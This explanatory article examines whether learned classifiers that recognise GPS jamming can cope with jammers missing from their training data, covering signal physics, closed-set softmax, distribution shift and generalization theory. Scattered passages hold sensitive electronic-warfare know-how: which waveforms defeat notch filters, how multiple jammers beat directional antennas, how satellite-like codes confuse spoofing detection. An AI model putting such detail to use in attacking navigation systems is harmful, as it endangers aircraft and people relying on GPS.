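# Learned military systems and threats missing from their training data: the case of a new GPS jammer

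## GPS jamming and the systems that learn to recognise it

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Its satellites broadcast precisely timed radio signals, and a receiver that picks up at least four of them can work out its position and the time. A GPS jammer transmits radio signals that drown these out. Aircraft, drones and guided weapons all use GPS, so jamming has become a routine part of electronic warfare, the military use of the radio spectrum to attack, protect or gather information.

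Some of the equipment that defends against jammers uses learned systems. Engineers fit the behaviour of these systems to recorded examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Such a system can quickly sort jamming signals that resemble the recordings. The worry is about a jammer whose signals resemble none of them, and people often say flatly that a model trained on the past cannot anticipate a new threat. Judging that claim requires knowing what a jammer does to a receiver and what a model does with the result.

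### Why GPS is easy to disturb

A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 km up. Its transmitter puts out about 50 watts, spread over 38 per cent of the Earth's surface, according to *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a presentation on the website of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. Penn State's *The Legacy Signals and Power Spectral Density Diagrams*, a course page, gives the minimum received power of the basic civilian signal as about 10⁻¹⁶ watt. RF Essentials' *Global Positioning System*, an engineering reference page, puts the signal 19 decibels below the receiver's noise floor, which makes it about eighty times weaker than the noise in the same band.

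A GPS receiver can pick a satellite's faint signal out of the noise because the satellite transmits a known code. The receiver generates its own copy of the code, slides it along the incoming samples, and at each position multiplies the two and adds up the products. When the copy lines up with the signal, the signal's contributions accumulate while the noise largely averages out. *JaGNet* (2025), a paper on detecting jamming, describes the result as a correlation peak that rises above the noise. The gain from this step is about 43 decibels, a factor of 20,000. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS Jamming Extends to Low-Earth Orbit as Pentagon Races to Bolster Constellation*, John Janeski of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre, compared the GPS signal to somebody whispering in a noisy room.

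A one-watt jammer ten kilometres from a receiver, with a clear line of sight, can cancel roughly the whole 20,000-fold gain that correlation provides. The standard free-space formula gives a received power of about 2 × 10⁻¹² watt, some 23,000 times that of the satellite signal. At one kilometre the jamming signal is a hundred times stronger again. Hills, buildings and antenna patterns change these numbers a good deal, but in almost any realistic setting the jammer benefits from being much closer than the satellite.

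### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming needs only enough radio energy in the right band, whereas spoofing transmits false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) definitions, which RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces, spoofing emissions mimic GNSS signals and jamming emissions do not. A jammed receiver typically loses its position, while a spoofed one may keep reporting a wrong position. FAA's *GPS Interference* notes that spoofing works on civilian receivers because the civilian signal carries no authentication.

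Avionics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, but current aircraft systems do not automatically detect spoofing, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers. The guide also cites a count of jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide that rose from 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day that August, largely because of spillover from conflict zones.

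Jamming and spoofing can be harder to tell apart in receiver data than their definitions suggest. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) reports tests that used received power and signal-to-noise readings to distinguish them. Accuracy was around 99 per cent for most combinations of receiver and jammer. The errors came mainly from a jammer that broadcast the same sort of pseudo-random code as the satellites. At some receivers, the power rose without a matching drop in signal quality, so the method reported spoofing.

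### Five jamming waveforms

Engineers usually look at a jamming signal in a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing power. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, computes which frequencies each slice contains, and sets the results side by side. *SPOC-Net* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of jamming recognition, uses recordings one millisecond long, with 20,000 samples each. Each slice lasts 6.4 microseconds, a new one begins every half microsecond, and the finished picture is a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. The GPS signal is weaker than the noise, so it is almost invisible in the picture, which shows the jammer's signal against a grainy background.

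Zeng and colleagues work with five basic waveforms.

| Waveform | What the jammer transmits | How it looks in a spectrogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single tone | One steady frequency | One unbroken horizontal line |
| Multitone | Several steady frequencies at once | Several parallel lines |
| Chirp | A frequency that sweeps across the band | A sloping line, often repeated |
| Pulsed tone | One frequency, switched on and off | Broken dashes |
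| Partial-band noise | Random noise confined to part of the band | A strip of grainy texture |

The type of jamming matters because no single remedy works against every type. A notch filter, which removes a narrow slice of frequencies, works well against a steady tone or a slow chirp, but fast wide chirps and pulsed signals violate its assumptions (Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı, 2026, *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*). Several tones at once can defeat a filter that has only one notch. A receiver that identifies the jamming waveform can select the right filter before it loses its lock on the satellites.

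Transmitters can also produce signals outside these five named types. *JSR-GFNet* (2026), another recognition paper, distinguishes several chirps by shape, including one whose frequency snaps back to the start after each sweep and one that dwells on a frequency and then moves quickly, leaving a tick mark in the spectrogram. According to the same paper, some digitally modulated jamming signals have the same power spectrum as plain noise. A spectrogram that keeps only magnitude and discards phase can then make the two indistinguishable, and more training on such spectrograms cannot recover the missing information.

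### From recording to label

Suppose a chirp jammer switches on near a receiver that carries a learned recogniser. The antenna picks up the satellites, the jammer and noise added together, and the receiver's front end turns the sum into digital samples. Software converts a short stretch of samples into a spectrogram and feeds it to a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with many adjustable numbers called weights (about 14 million trainable parameters in the network of Zeng and colleagues). The network outputs one score for each class of jammer.

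Scores can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into figures that look like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the score for class k, C is the number of classes, and p_k is the share that class k receives. If the scores are 4 for chirp, 2 for pulsed tone, 1 for multitone and 0 for each of the other two, softmax gives chirp 82 per cent, pulsed tone 11 per cent, multitone 4 per cent, and the other two 1.5 per cent each. The recogniser outputs the label "chirp", and the receiver switches on the filter its designers chose for chirps.

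A model of this kind is a closed-set classifier, which means it must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained on. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, and none of them stands for "something else". Softmax also responds only to the differences between scores. If all five scores were ten lower, as might happen if the picture matched no class well, the output would still be 82 per cent chirp. A high figure therefore means only that the picture matches chirp better than the other four classes, and the match may still be poor.

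Most learned recognisers of GNSS jamming can choose only from a fixed set of classes, according to Zeng and colleagues. Their own network scores each of the five waveforms separately so that it can report mixtures, but it has no output for a sixth. Soner and colleagues use small decision trees instead of a neural network, which suit a receiver's limited memory, but these also assign every signal to one of seven families, including "quiet".

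### Training, validation and test data

Training software sets the network's weights using labelled recordings. It runs the network on an example, compares the output with the true label, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct class would score higher next time. In a standard classifier, these adjustments reduce −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The software repeats this process many thousands of times. Developers use a separate validation set, which plays no part in the adjustments, to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They use the test set only after every choice is final.

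Zeng and colleagues use separate data for training, model selection and testing. They train the model on recordings of single jammers and on mixtures that software composes from the clean jammer signals. They use separately recorded mixtures to choose which version to keep, and another 14,220 recorded mixtures to calculate the final score.

That score estimates performance on new recordings from the training distribution, which is the pattern of cases, and their relative frequency, from which the examples came. It may not hold under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those in the training distribution.

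Good recordings of jamming are also scarce, because jamming satellite navigation is illegal, even for researchers. In *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025) describe one way around this, a sensor station beside a German motorway that records signals from jammers drivers carry in their vehicles. The team added recordings from large indoor halls and the Austrian Alps. Earlier studies, they write, had relied on synthetic data or controlled laboratories. Military developers face a worse shortage, because an enemy has good reason not to transmit with a new jammer until it is useful.

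### Threat libraries, and receivers with nothing learned

Military equipment recognised enemy signals long before it used neural networks, usually by comparing what it received with a threat library, a stored set of descriptions of known enemy signals. The clearest example is the radar warning receiver, which shows an aircrew which radars are pointing at them. *Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, describes the steps. The receiver measures each incoming pulse's frequency, width, direction and time of arrival. It groups pulses that probably come from the same radar, works out the interval between pulses in each group, and searches the library for an entry with matching values. Intelligence units that record foreign signals in depth supply the entries.

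The F-35 fighter stores the corresponding data in mission data files. Engineers in the United States study what aircraft sensors record, decide whether anything has changed enough to matter, and write the update, as an Air Force commander explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

A library and a trained classifier both depend on what somebody managed to record. An engineer can read a library entry, correct it or add one without touching the others, whereas what a network has learned is spread across all its weights. A matcher with sensible tolerances can also report no match, which a closed-set classifier cannot do. The classifier, however, can handle variation that nobody wrote down. Soner and colleagues argue that hand-written rules work for well-separated classes and strong signals but scale badly as jammers multiply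 and conditions change.

Some defences against GPS jamming work without recordings of past jammers and without identifying the new one. A controlled reception pattern antenna uses several elements to detect the direction of a strong interfering signal and block reception from that side. The arrangement of jammers can still defeat it, for instance if they transmit from more directions than its elements can block.

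### Where learned components are in use or development

One use of machine learning is in threat warning. Raytheon, a subsidiary of the American defence company RTX, finished flight tests of a radar warning receiver with machine learning in early 2025. RTX (2025) called it the first of its kind for a fourth-generation aircraft, the class of fighters before the F-35, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the company expected the US Air Force to start buying it that year. In work on jammer identification, Soner and colleagues measured the demands their classifiers place on a compact anti-jam antenna unit made by the Istanbul firm EDGE Microwave.

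Automatic choice of countermeasures is less mature. The goal, which the trade press calls cognitive electronic warfare, is to build systems that sense, respond and keep learning during a mission. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) reported that some tools had been sent for testing and evaluation but none was yet in full operational use. In *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026), Karen Haigh, a consultant who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, places such systems on a spectrum from plain lookup to full learning and advises developers to move along it in small steps.

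Learned systems are further along in drones because of jamming. A jammer that cuts the radio link between pilot and drone near the target can make the flight fail, so developers put a neural network on board. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people in Ukraine still fly the drones by hand, while networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. By October both Russia and Ukraine were using AI-powered drones, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). These networks read camera images, so an unfamiliar jamming waveform does not confuse them as it might confuse a jammer classifier, but a vehicle under unfamiliar camouflage could.

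### Four tasks inside one word

Anticipating a threat, in the strict sense, means preparing for it before a force first meets it in use. The objection that a learned system "cannot anticipate" a new jammer usually also covers three other tasks: noticing that something unfamiliar is present, identifying it, and countering it. The Air Force Academy's lesson divides a warning system's work into observing, detecting, classifying and alerting, all of which begin only when a signal arrives. People do the preparation earlier, when they build the library.

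A system can succeed at detecting, identifying or countering a jammer and still fail at another of these tasks. A simple power monitor can detect a new jammer without identifying it, and the directional antenna can counter a jammer that nobody has identified. A closed-set classifier can also encounter a new jammer without anyone noticing that it is new. For example, a network trained only on chirps that snap back to their starting frequency might label a tick-shaped chirp "chirp" and switch on the chirp filter. If the filter happens to work, the receiver keeps its position and the new waveform is logged as a known type.

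## What makes a threat new to a model

A threat is new to a model if it falls outside the model's training distribution. The tick-shaped chirp is new to a network trained only on chirps whose frequency jumps straight back to the start after each sweep, although an engineer who follows the field may have known the shape for years. A newly built jammer that transmits an ordinary steady tone is not new to a model trained on such tones.

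### How the data can change

Let x stand for an input, such as a spectrogram, and y for its correct label, such as "chirp". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that picture with that label. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift (another name for distribution shift) as any difference between the old joint distribution and the new one. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

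$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

The named forms of shift are changes in one or another of these factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y|x), the correct reading of any given input, stays the same. Heublein and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, placed two antennas side by side in an indoor hall and recorded the same chirps through both. The chirps left different patterns in the two sets of spectrograms, so a network trained on one set would receive unfamiliar inputs from the other. This can happen without enemy action. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US report on testing Air Force AI, lists dirt on a sensor and an update to its software as causes. An enemy who chooses signals deliberately can make the training data outdated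 much faster.

In prior probability shift, the frequencies of the classes, P(y), change, while the way each class looks, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, recordings without interference make up 99.86 per cent of one Fraunhofer highway test set and 1.4 per cent of one indoor test set. Suppose that in both places a faint smudge is a hundred times likelier to appear when a jammer is on than when the band is clean. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a smudge indicates a jammer is then 99.99 per cent indoors and about 12 per cent on the highway. So P(y|x), the probability of a class given the signal, can change even though no jammer looks any different. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) also makes this point.

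If the new frequencies are known, software can correct the model's output without retraining:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}}{\sum_k P_{\text{old}}(k\mid x)\,\dfrac{P_{\text{new}}(k)}{P_{\text{old}}(k)}}$$

The catch is that a force arriving in a new theatre seldom knows how common each jammer is there.

Concept shift is a change in what an input means, so P(y|x) differs. Labels that describe a signal's shape are fairly safe from it, since a sloping line is a chirp by definition, but labels that describe purpose or origin are more exposed. In the tests with low-cost receivers, for example, readings that normally indicated spoofing could also come from a jammer that broadcast satellite-like codes. According to *Shift Happens*, concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between input and label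 has changed in an unknown way.

Finally, a class can appear in use that had no label in training, so P(k) goes from zero to above zero. The correction above for changed class frequencies fails here because it would have to divide by zero, and a closed-set classifier has no output for class k anyway. *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from two areas of an authorised open-air jamming trial on the island of Andøya. The jamming in the first area consisted of steady tones, sweeps and pseudo-random codes. The second area added triangular sweeps, among other types. A classifier trained only on recordings from the first area would have no label for a triangular sweep.

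These forms overlap more than their notation suggests. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a single change can satisfy the usual definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), it is impossible to tell the two apart from data alone. Suppose a receiver moves to a new site and records twice as many smudges. The model's old percentages for each picture still hold if this is covariate shift, but they need correcting if it is prior probability shift. Someone has to label a few of the recordings to find out which it is.

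### Five grades of novelty

The forms of shift describe how data change. An engineer also needs to know how much of the old training is still useful and what it would take to fix the rest. Novelty ranges from mild to severe on these two measures.

| Grade | Example | What the system lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known jammer, new place or receiver | A chirp recorded indoors turns up beside a motorway | Recordings from the new surroundings |
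| Known waveform, new settings | A chirp sweeps 60 MHz where the training examples stopped at 40 | Examples over a wider range |
| New combination of known waveforms | A steady tone and a pulsed tone arrive together | An output that can report that mixture |
| Unseen waveform | A triangular sweep reaches a model trained on other shapes | A class, and examples to fit it |
| Harm the sensor does not record | A jammer works in a band the recorder does not cover | A different sensor |

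The grades rank the repair a system needs, which poorly predicts how much accuracy it loses. A classifier can fail on a threat with a mild grade yet perform well on one a grade higher.

### The same jamming in new surroundings

Heublein and colleagues ran the broadest test of new surroundings. They used six sets of recordings: two from German highways, three from a large indoor hall, and one from both the hall and a small laboratory. They matched the labels so that "no interference" and each kind of jamming meant the same thing in every set. They trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on each set ten times from different random starting points and tested it on all six. They also trained it on all the sources together.

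The network reached 99.9 per cent accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same highway source, but lost much of that accuracy on recordings from another source. The paper describes training indoors and testing on the highway as "ineffective". Training on all the sources together brought accuracy to about 91 per cent. Randomly flipping, cropping and brightening the training pictures, and adding noise to them, also helped on unfamiliar sources, but gave no further improvement once the network had trained on all of them.

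The 99.9 per cent score on the first highway deserves some caution, because 39,315 of the 39,370 test recordings made there contain no interference. A program that labelled every recording "no interference" would score 99.86 per cent. The same program would score only about 94 per cent on the second highway, so the network's result there is more impressive.

The experiment also tests new surroundings more than new jammers. The researchers deliberately matched the kinds of jamming, while the antennas, distances and echoes changed. The devices also differed somewhat, because a signal generator produced the jamming indoors, while handheld and cigarette-lighter jammers produced it on the roads.

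A companion study, *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization* (Heublein, Feigl and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of the surroundings better and reports its scores. It kept the same hall and signal generator but moved absorbing walls around between the generator and the antenna. A network trained in the open hall scored at least 98 per cent in most arrangements, but 58, 49 and 34 per cent in the three that absorbed the signal most heavily.

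A network trained in the worst of those arrangements scored 100 per cent there, so the walls had left enough of the signal in the recordings for a network to use. That network also scored at least 96 per cent everywhere else. Training on faint, distorted signals carried over to clear ones, but not the reverse. This is probably the most useful result in the study for anyone planning a recording campaign.

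A classifier can be adapted to this grade of novelty with few labelled examples and no redesign. *Achieving Generalization in Orchestrating GNSS Interference Monitoring Stations Through Pseudo-Labeling* (Heublein, Feigl and colleagues, 2024) describes adapting networks trained on indoor or other highway recordings to a new highway. With five labelled chirp recordings, 61 labelled clean ones, and unlabelled recordings that the networks labelled themselves, accuracy reached 98.5 to 99 per cent. High accuracy was easier to achieve because the networks only had to distinguish chirps from no interference, and most of the recordings were clean.

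The Norwegian trial is harder to interpret. Heublein and colleagues report nearly 99 per cent accuracy within an area and "substantial" drops between areas. The second area also had waveforms that the first did not, so the effect of changing location can't be separated from the effect of unseen waveform types.

### The same waveform with new settings

A jammer's operator can change its bandwidth or power without changing the basic waveform. Heublein and colleagues compared two ways of dividing their indoor-hall recordings into training and test data, one with the same interference settings, such as bandwidth, in both sets and one with different settings.

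How new a signal is to a model depends partly on what the model has to identify. When the training and test signals had different settings instead of the same ones, the network's accuracy in identifying the type of interference fell only from 99.88 to 96.15 per cent. Its accuracy in sorting the same signals by power fell from 86.42 to 55.96 per cent. A chirp twice as wide still appears as a slope in the picture, so its type remains recognisable, but the picture's brightness is a much less dependable clue to transmitter power once other conditions have changed.

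### New combinations of known waveforms

An enemy can switch on two familiar jammers at once. A classifier that gives each recording one label needs a separate class for every mixture, and the number of mixtures grows quickly with the number of jammer types. To avoid this, Zeng and colleagues designed their network, SPOC-Net, to score each jammer type separately.

Five waveforms make 20 possible mixtures of two or three. The researchers dropped the four that contain both a steady tone and a multitone, because the two can be hard to tell apart in a spectrogram, leaving 16. Ten of these were available during development. The other six were not used to train the model, choose a version of it or tune its decisions. They appeared only in the final test, in 5,333 recordings. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every waveform present and no others.

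SPOC-Net was exactly right on 80.89 per cent of the unfamiliar mixtures. The next best model, a ResNet18 adapted to give one output per waveform, reached 62.12 per cent. A different rival did best on the ten familiar mixtures, with 82.00 per cent to SPOC-Net's 80.57, but fell to 50.85 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. The gap was widest for a steady tone combined with a pulsed tone, which SPOC-Net recognised in 87.7 per cent of cases and no rival recognised in more than 19.8 per cent.

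The network gets there by combining two kinds of evidence. One part estimates the probability p_k that each waveform k is present, and another estimates how many waveforms there are. Leaving out some tuning weights, the score for a candidate set A is:

$$\text{score}(A) = \prod_{k\in A} p_k \prod_{k\notin A}(1-p_k)\times P(\text{number of waveforms} = |A|)$$

Suppose one part of the network clearly detects a steady tone and a pulsed tone but gives a possible chirp a probability of only 30 per cent. On that evidence alone, leaving the chirp out scores 0.7 and including it scores 0.3. If the other part gives an 80 per cent probability of three waveforms and 20 per cent of two, the scores become 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 without the chirp and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 with it, so the network reports all three. It doesn't need an earlier example of that combination to make this calculation.

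Signal strength affected SPOC-Net's accuracy more than familiarity did. Across all 16 mixtures, it was right at least 99.49 per cent of the time when the jamming was as strong as the noise or stronger, but only 16.59 per cent of the time when the jamming had a hundredth of the noise power. Most of its errors on three-part mixtures came from missing a component, which led it to classify 29 per cent of these mixtures as two-part.

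The gap of nearly 19 points calls for some caution because it reflects differences between whole procedures. The rivals trained on recorded mixtures and used one version of each picture, while SPOC-Net trained on composed mixtures and averaged its answer over four versions. The result also comes from a single choice of six mixtures, with the jamming sent through cables. The list of permitted answers included the six unfamiliar mixtures from the start. That is reasonable when the ingredients are known, but it means the test did not measure whether the network could detect something outside the list.

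### Unseen waveforms and harm outside the recording

Zeng and colleagues state that unknown waveforms are outside their task. Given a sixth waveform, SPOC-Net would still have to return one of its 16 mixtures. Its success with new combinations is good evidence that it can handle new mixtures of known waveforms, but no evidence that it can recognise a new waveform. Open-set recognition, which lets a model answer "unknown", addresses a different problem.

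Whether a signal counts as a new setting or an unseen waveform depends on how the signals are labelled. The log of the Norwegian trial lists triangular sweeps separately from several kinds of chirp. If they had all been labelled "sweep", a triangular sweep would be a familiar waveform with unusual settings. Similarly, the combined signal from two jammers that each transmit a steady tone could be called a new combination or an ordinary multitone. For the receiver, a better test than the name is whether the countermeasure chosen for the old signal also works on the new one.

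In the most severe grade, the recordings miss some or all of the threat, however well they are labeled. In Norway, Heublein and colleagues recorded 50 MHz of bandwidth with a compact single-antenna receiver and 100 MHz with an antenna array. Some of the jammers swept across about 100 MHz. The compact receiver's data under-represent such wideband signals, and a model trained on them would learn little about the edges of the sweep. Spectrograms can miss spoofing as well, because a false satellite signal no stronger than a real one lies below the noise. Recordings one millisecond long also cannot reveal a jammer whose pattern unfolds over ten seconds.

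More training on the same kind of recording does not help with any of these. They require a wider-band receiver, a longer recording or a second source of evidence, such as an inertial sensor whose readings conflict with the reported position.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose an ally has recorded a jammer that one's own force has never met, and the recordings are not in the training set. The waveform is an unseen type for the model, but the force can still anticipate the jammer in the strict sense by getting the recordings and retraining before first contact. Retraining would replace a severe kind of novelty with the mildest one, since only the antennas and receivers would differ from those in the ally's recordings. The Fraunhofer results suggest that the change of receivers would still reduce accuracy somewhat. If secrecy rules keep the recordings in the ally's archive, the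 model fails on a threat that the alliance had already recorded.

A threat can also be new to the model but familiar to its operator. The organisers of the Norwegian trial publish a plan of what they transmit, where and when. Anyone in the test area who had the plan would know that a triangular sweep was being transmitted, but a classifier trained in the other area had no label for it. The operator and the model can cope together if the display shows the spectrogram and allows time to overrule the label. But if the receiver picks a filter within a fraction of a second and logs only "chirp", the operator may never look at the signal.

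An old jamming technique that returns to use could fall into any of several grades of novelty, depending on what happened to its recordings. If the training set still contains plenty of them, only the class frequencies have changed. The model has a label for the technique but will tend to underestimate its probability. If engineers made the recordings with equipment that has since gone out of service, the technique counts as a known jammer seen through a new receiver. If they dropped the recordings when the threat seemed obsolete, the technique is an unseen type for a model trained afterwards, even if retired officers remember it.

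A class can also be present in the training data but very rare. In the first highway set, one kind of jamming has seven training recordings out of more than 157,000. That jammer is known by the definitions above, and its label is among the network's outputs. But the test set contains only two examples of it, so a network that got both wrong would lose only 0.005 percentage points of accuracy.

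## Why past data give no guarantee about a new jammer

People who say that a learned system "cannot anticipate" a new jammer usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Training software selects a model because it makes few errors on past examples.
2. The mathematical guarantee that the model will also make few errors in future assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as those examples.
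3. The signals of a new jammer do not come from that distribution.
4. Therefore the guarantee does not cover the new jammer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, which are close to true for an unseen waveform. The mathematics does not support the stronger conclusion that the model will fail, although people often draw it.

### From training error to a guarantee

Training error is the share of past examples that a model gets wrong. For a model h and n examples, each with an input x_i and a correct label y_i, it is:

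$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so a model that mislabels 20 of 1,000 recordings has a training error of 2 per cent. Training software lowers −log p instead of the number of mistakes, because that number does not vary smoothly with the weights.

A user cares more about R(h), the model's error rate over the whole distribution from which the examples came. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple bound that connects the two. When each error counts as 0 or 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

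$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The square root works like the margin of error in an opinion poll. The share of mistakes in n independent draws is usually close to the true rate, and the margin shrinks as n grows. The analyst chooses δ, the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, often 5 per cent.

Training software searches through an enormous number of models, and one of them may fit the examples by chance. To account for this, the analyst divides a total weight of 1 among all the models before looking at the data. P(h) is the weight given to the model the software later selects, and a smaller weight means a wider margin.

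The margin depends heavily on how the analyst divides the weight. Suppose a network has 14 million 32-bit parameters, about the size of SPOC-Net. If every possible setting of those parameters gets the same weight, 100,000 examples give a margin of about 3,900 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Wilson recommends giving more weight to models that compress into a small file. He cites a bound of this kind for an image classifier with millions of parameters. With at least 95 per cent probability, the classifier's error on a standard set of small photographs is no more than 16.6 per cent.

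*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that held-out data give a tight margin more easily. If developers finish a model before they look at the test set, the bound has to cover only that one model, so P(h) is 1 and its term is zero. With 14,220 test recordings, the number Zeng and colleagues used, and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is about one percentage point. This assumes that the recordings are independent, which is probably not quite true of recordings made minutes apart on the same equipment.

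An analyst can calculate the right-hand side without knowing anything about the future. But R(h) is the average error over the distribution that supplied the examples, so it describes future performance only if future data come from the same distribution. When a new jammer appears, R(h) may still be low, but it is no longer the error rate that the user needs.

### A bound for a changed distribution

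Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a guarantee would require when the distribution does change. Their theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "jamming" and "no jamming". Call the old distribution S, for source, and the new one T, for target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the family under consideration satisfies:

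$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log\frac{2}{\delta}}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the model's error rate on the new signals. The table defines each term on the right and lists what a force would need to calculate it.

| Term | Meaning | Before first contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε_S(h) | Error rate on the old distribution | Available, from a test set |
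| ½ d̂ | How differently the models in the family behave on old and new inputs | Needs recordings of the new jammer, though not labels |
| Square root | Allowance for having only m′ recordings from each side; d measures how flexible the family is | m′ is zero for the new jammer |
| λ | Lowest combined error that any single model in the family achieves on old and new signals | Needs correctly labelled recordings of the new jammer |

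The divergence d̂ is calculated by comparing how often pairs of models disagree on the old recordings and on the new ones. If two models disagree on 1 per cent of the old recordings and 61 per cent of the new ones, the gap is 60 points. d̂ is twice the largest such gap over all pairs in the family. With only two labels, one of the models must be wrong each time they differ, so at least one of this pair must be wrong on 30 per cent or more of the new recordings. The old recordings give little basis for choosing between the two, because the models disagree on only 1 per cent of them.

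The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on the old and new signals. If it is large, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, training on old data alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new signals. λ may well be small if the task is only to detect whether jamming is present. But if the task is to name the waveform, and the new waveform belongs to a sixth class, every five-class model is wrong on every new signal. The theorem does not formally cover that task, but the same reasoning applies.

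Without recordings of the new jammer, the force could assume the largest possible divergence. Half the divergence would then be 1, so the bound would allow an error rate of 100 per cent and rule nothing out. If an ally supplied recordings, the force could estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell old recordings from new ones. The better this classifier did, the larger the divergence would be.

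Even then, the bound would rarely give a usable number for a deep network. If d is about as large as the number of weights, 14 million, the square-root term alone exceeds 100 per cent until there are roughly ten billion recordings from each side. The bound is more useful for identifying what a force would have to find out. It is also only an upper limit, so the actual error on the new jammer may be far lower.

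### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Some people cite the "no free lunch" theorem as a stronger form of the argument. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many possible problems.

The following example adapts one about bowls of oatmeal from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Jamming signals can be sorted into eight kinds by whether they sweep, whether they pulse and whether they are wideband. Suppose a force knows whether a certain filter works against six of these kinds and has to guess about the other two.

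The filter may work on both of those two, on neither, on only the first or on only the second. Any prediction an algorithm makes about them is entirely right in one of these four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If the four cases are equally likely, the algorithm's average error is one half, the same as tossing a coin, no matter how it used the other six.

The result depends on treating the four cases as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, in which case it is no surprise that nobody can learn from them. The weighting also implies, oddly, that a developer who picks the model with the worst score on held-out recordings does as well, on average, as one who picks the best.

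Wolpert does not think the world is uniformly random either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) writes that the theorems are not an argument for weighting all problems equally, and that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. But he insists that anyone who relies on an algorithm needs an assumption about the world that favours it. Pointing out that the world is not uniformly random does not supply that assumption.

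In his 1996 paper, Wolpert denies that low training error, a simple family of models and plenty of data together ensure low error outside the training set. This doesn't contradict the bound given two sections earlier, because the bound applies to error averaged over all inputs, including those in the training set, while Wolpert counts only error on inputs outside it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a claim that is weaker than the theorem's and needs no uniform weighting: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So a recogniser's success against a new jammer depends on the assumptions built into it as well as on the amount of data. The theorem gives no reason to expect failure against any particular jammer. It also isn't specific to a changing enemy, since it applies to unseen inputs even when the world stays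 the same.

### A label for a signal that has none

Missing guarantees would matter less if a recogniser reliably became hesitant in front of a new signal. Suppose an enemy introduces a jammer that climbs across the band in steps, holding each frequency briefly before jumping to the next. In a spectrogram it looks like a staircase. A recogniser trained on the five basic waveforms might give it scores of 2.1 for single tone, 0.3 for multitone, 6.4 for chirp, 1.0 for pulsed tone and 0.2 for partial-band noise. Softmax then gives:

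$$p_{\text{chirp}} = \frac{e^{6.4}}{e^{2.1}+e^{0.3}+e^{6.4}+e^{1.0}+e^{0.2}} = \frac{601.8}{615.3} \approx 0.98$$

The other four classes share the remaining 2 per cent. Even if the designers had set the receiver to act only on labels scored above 90 per cent, it would still have switched on the chirp filter. That filter might follow the staircase well enough, or lose the signal at every jump.

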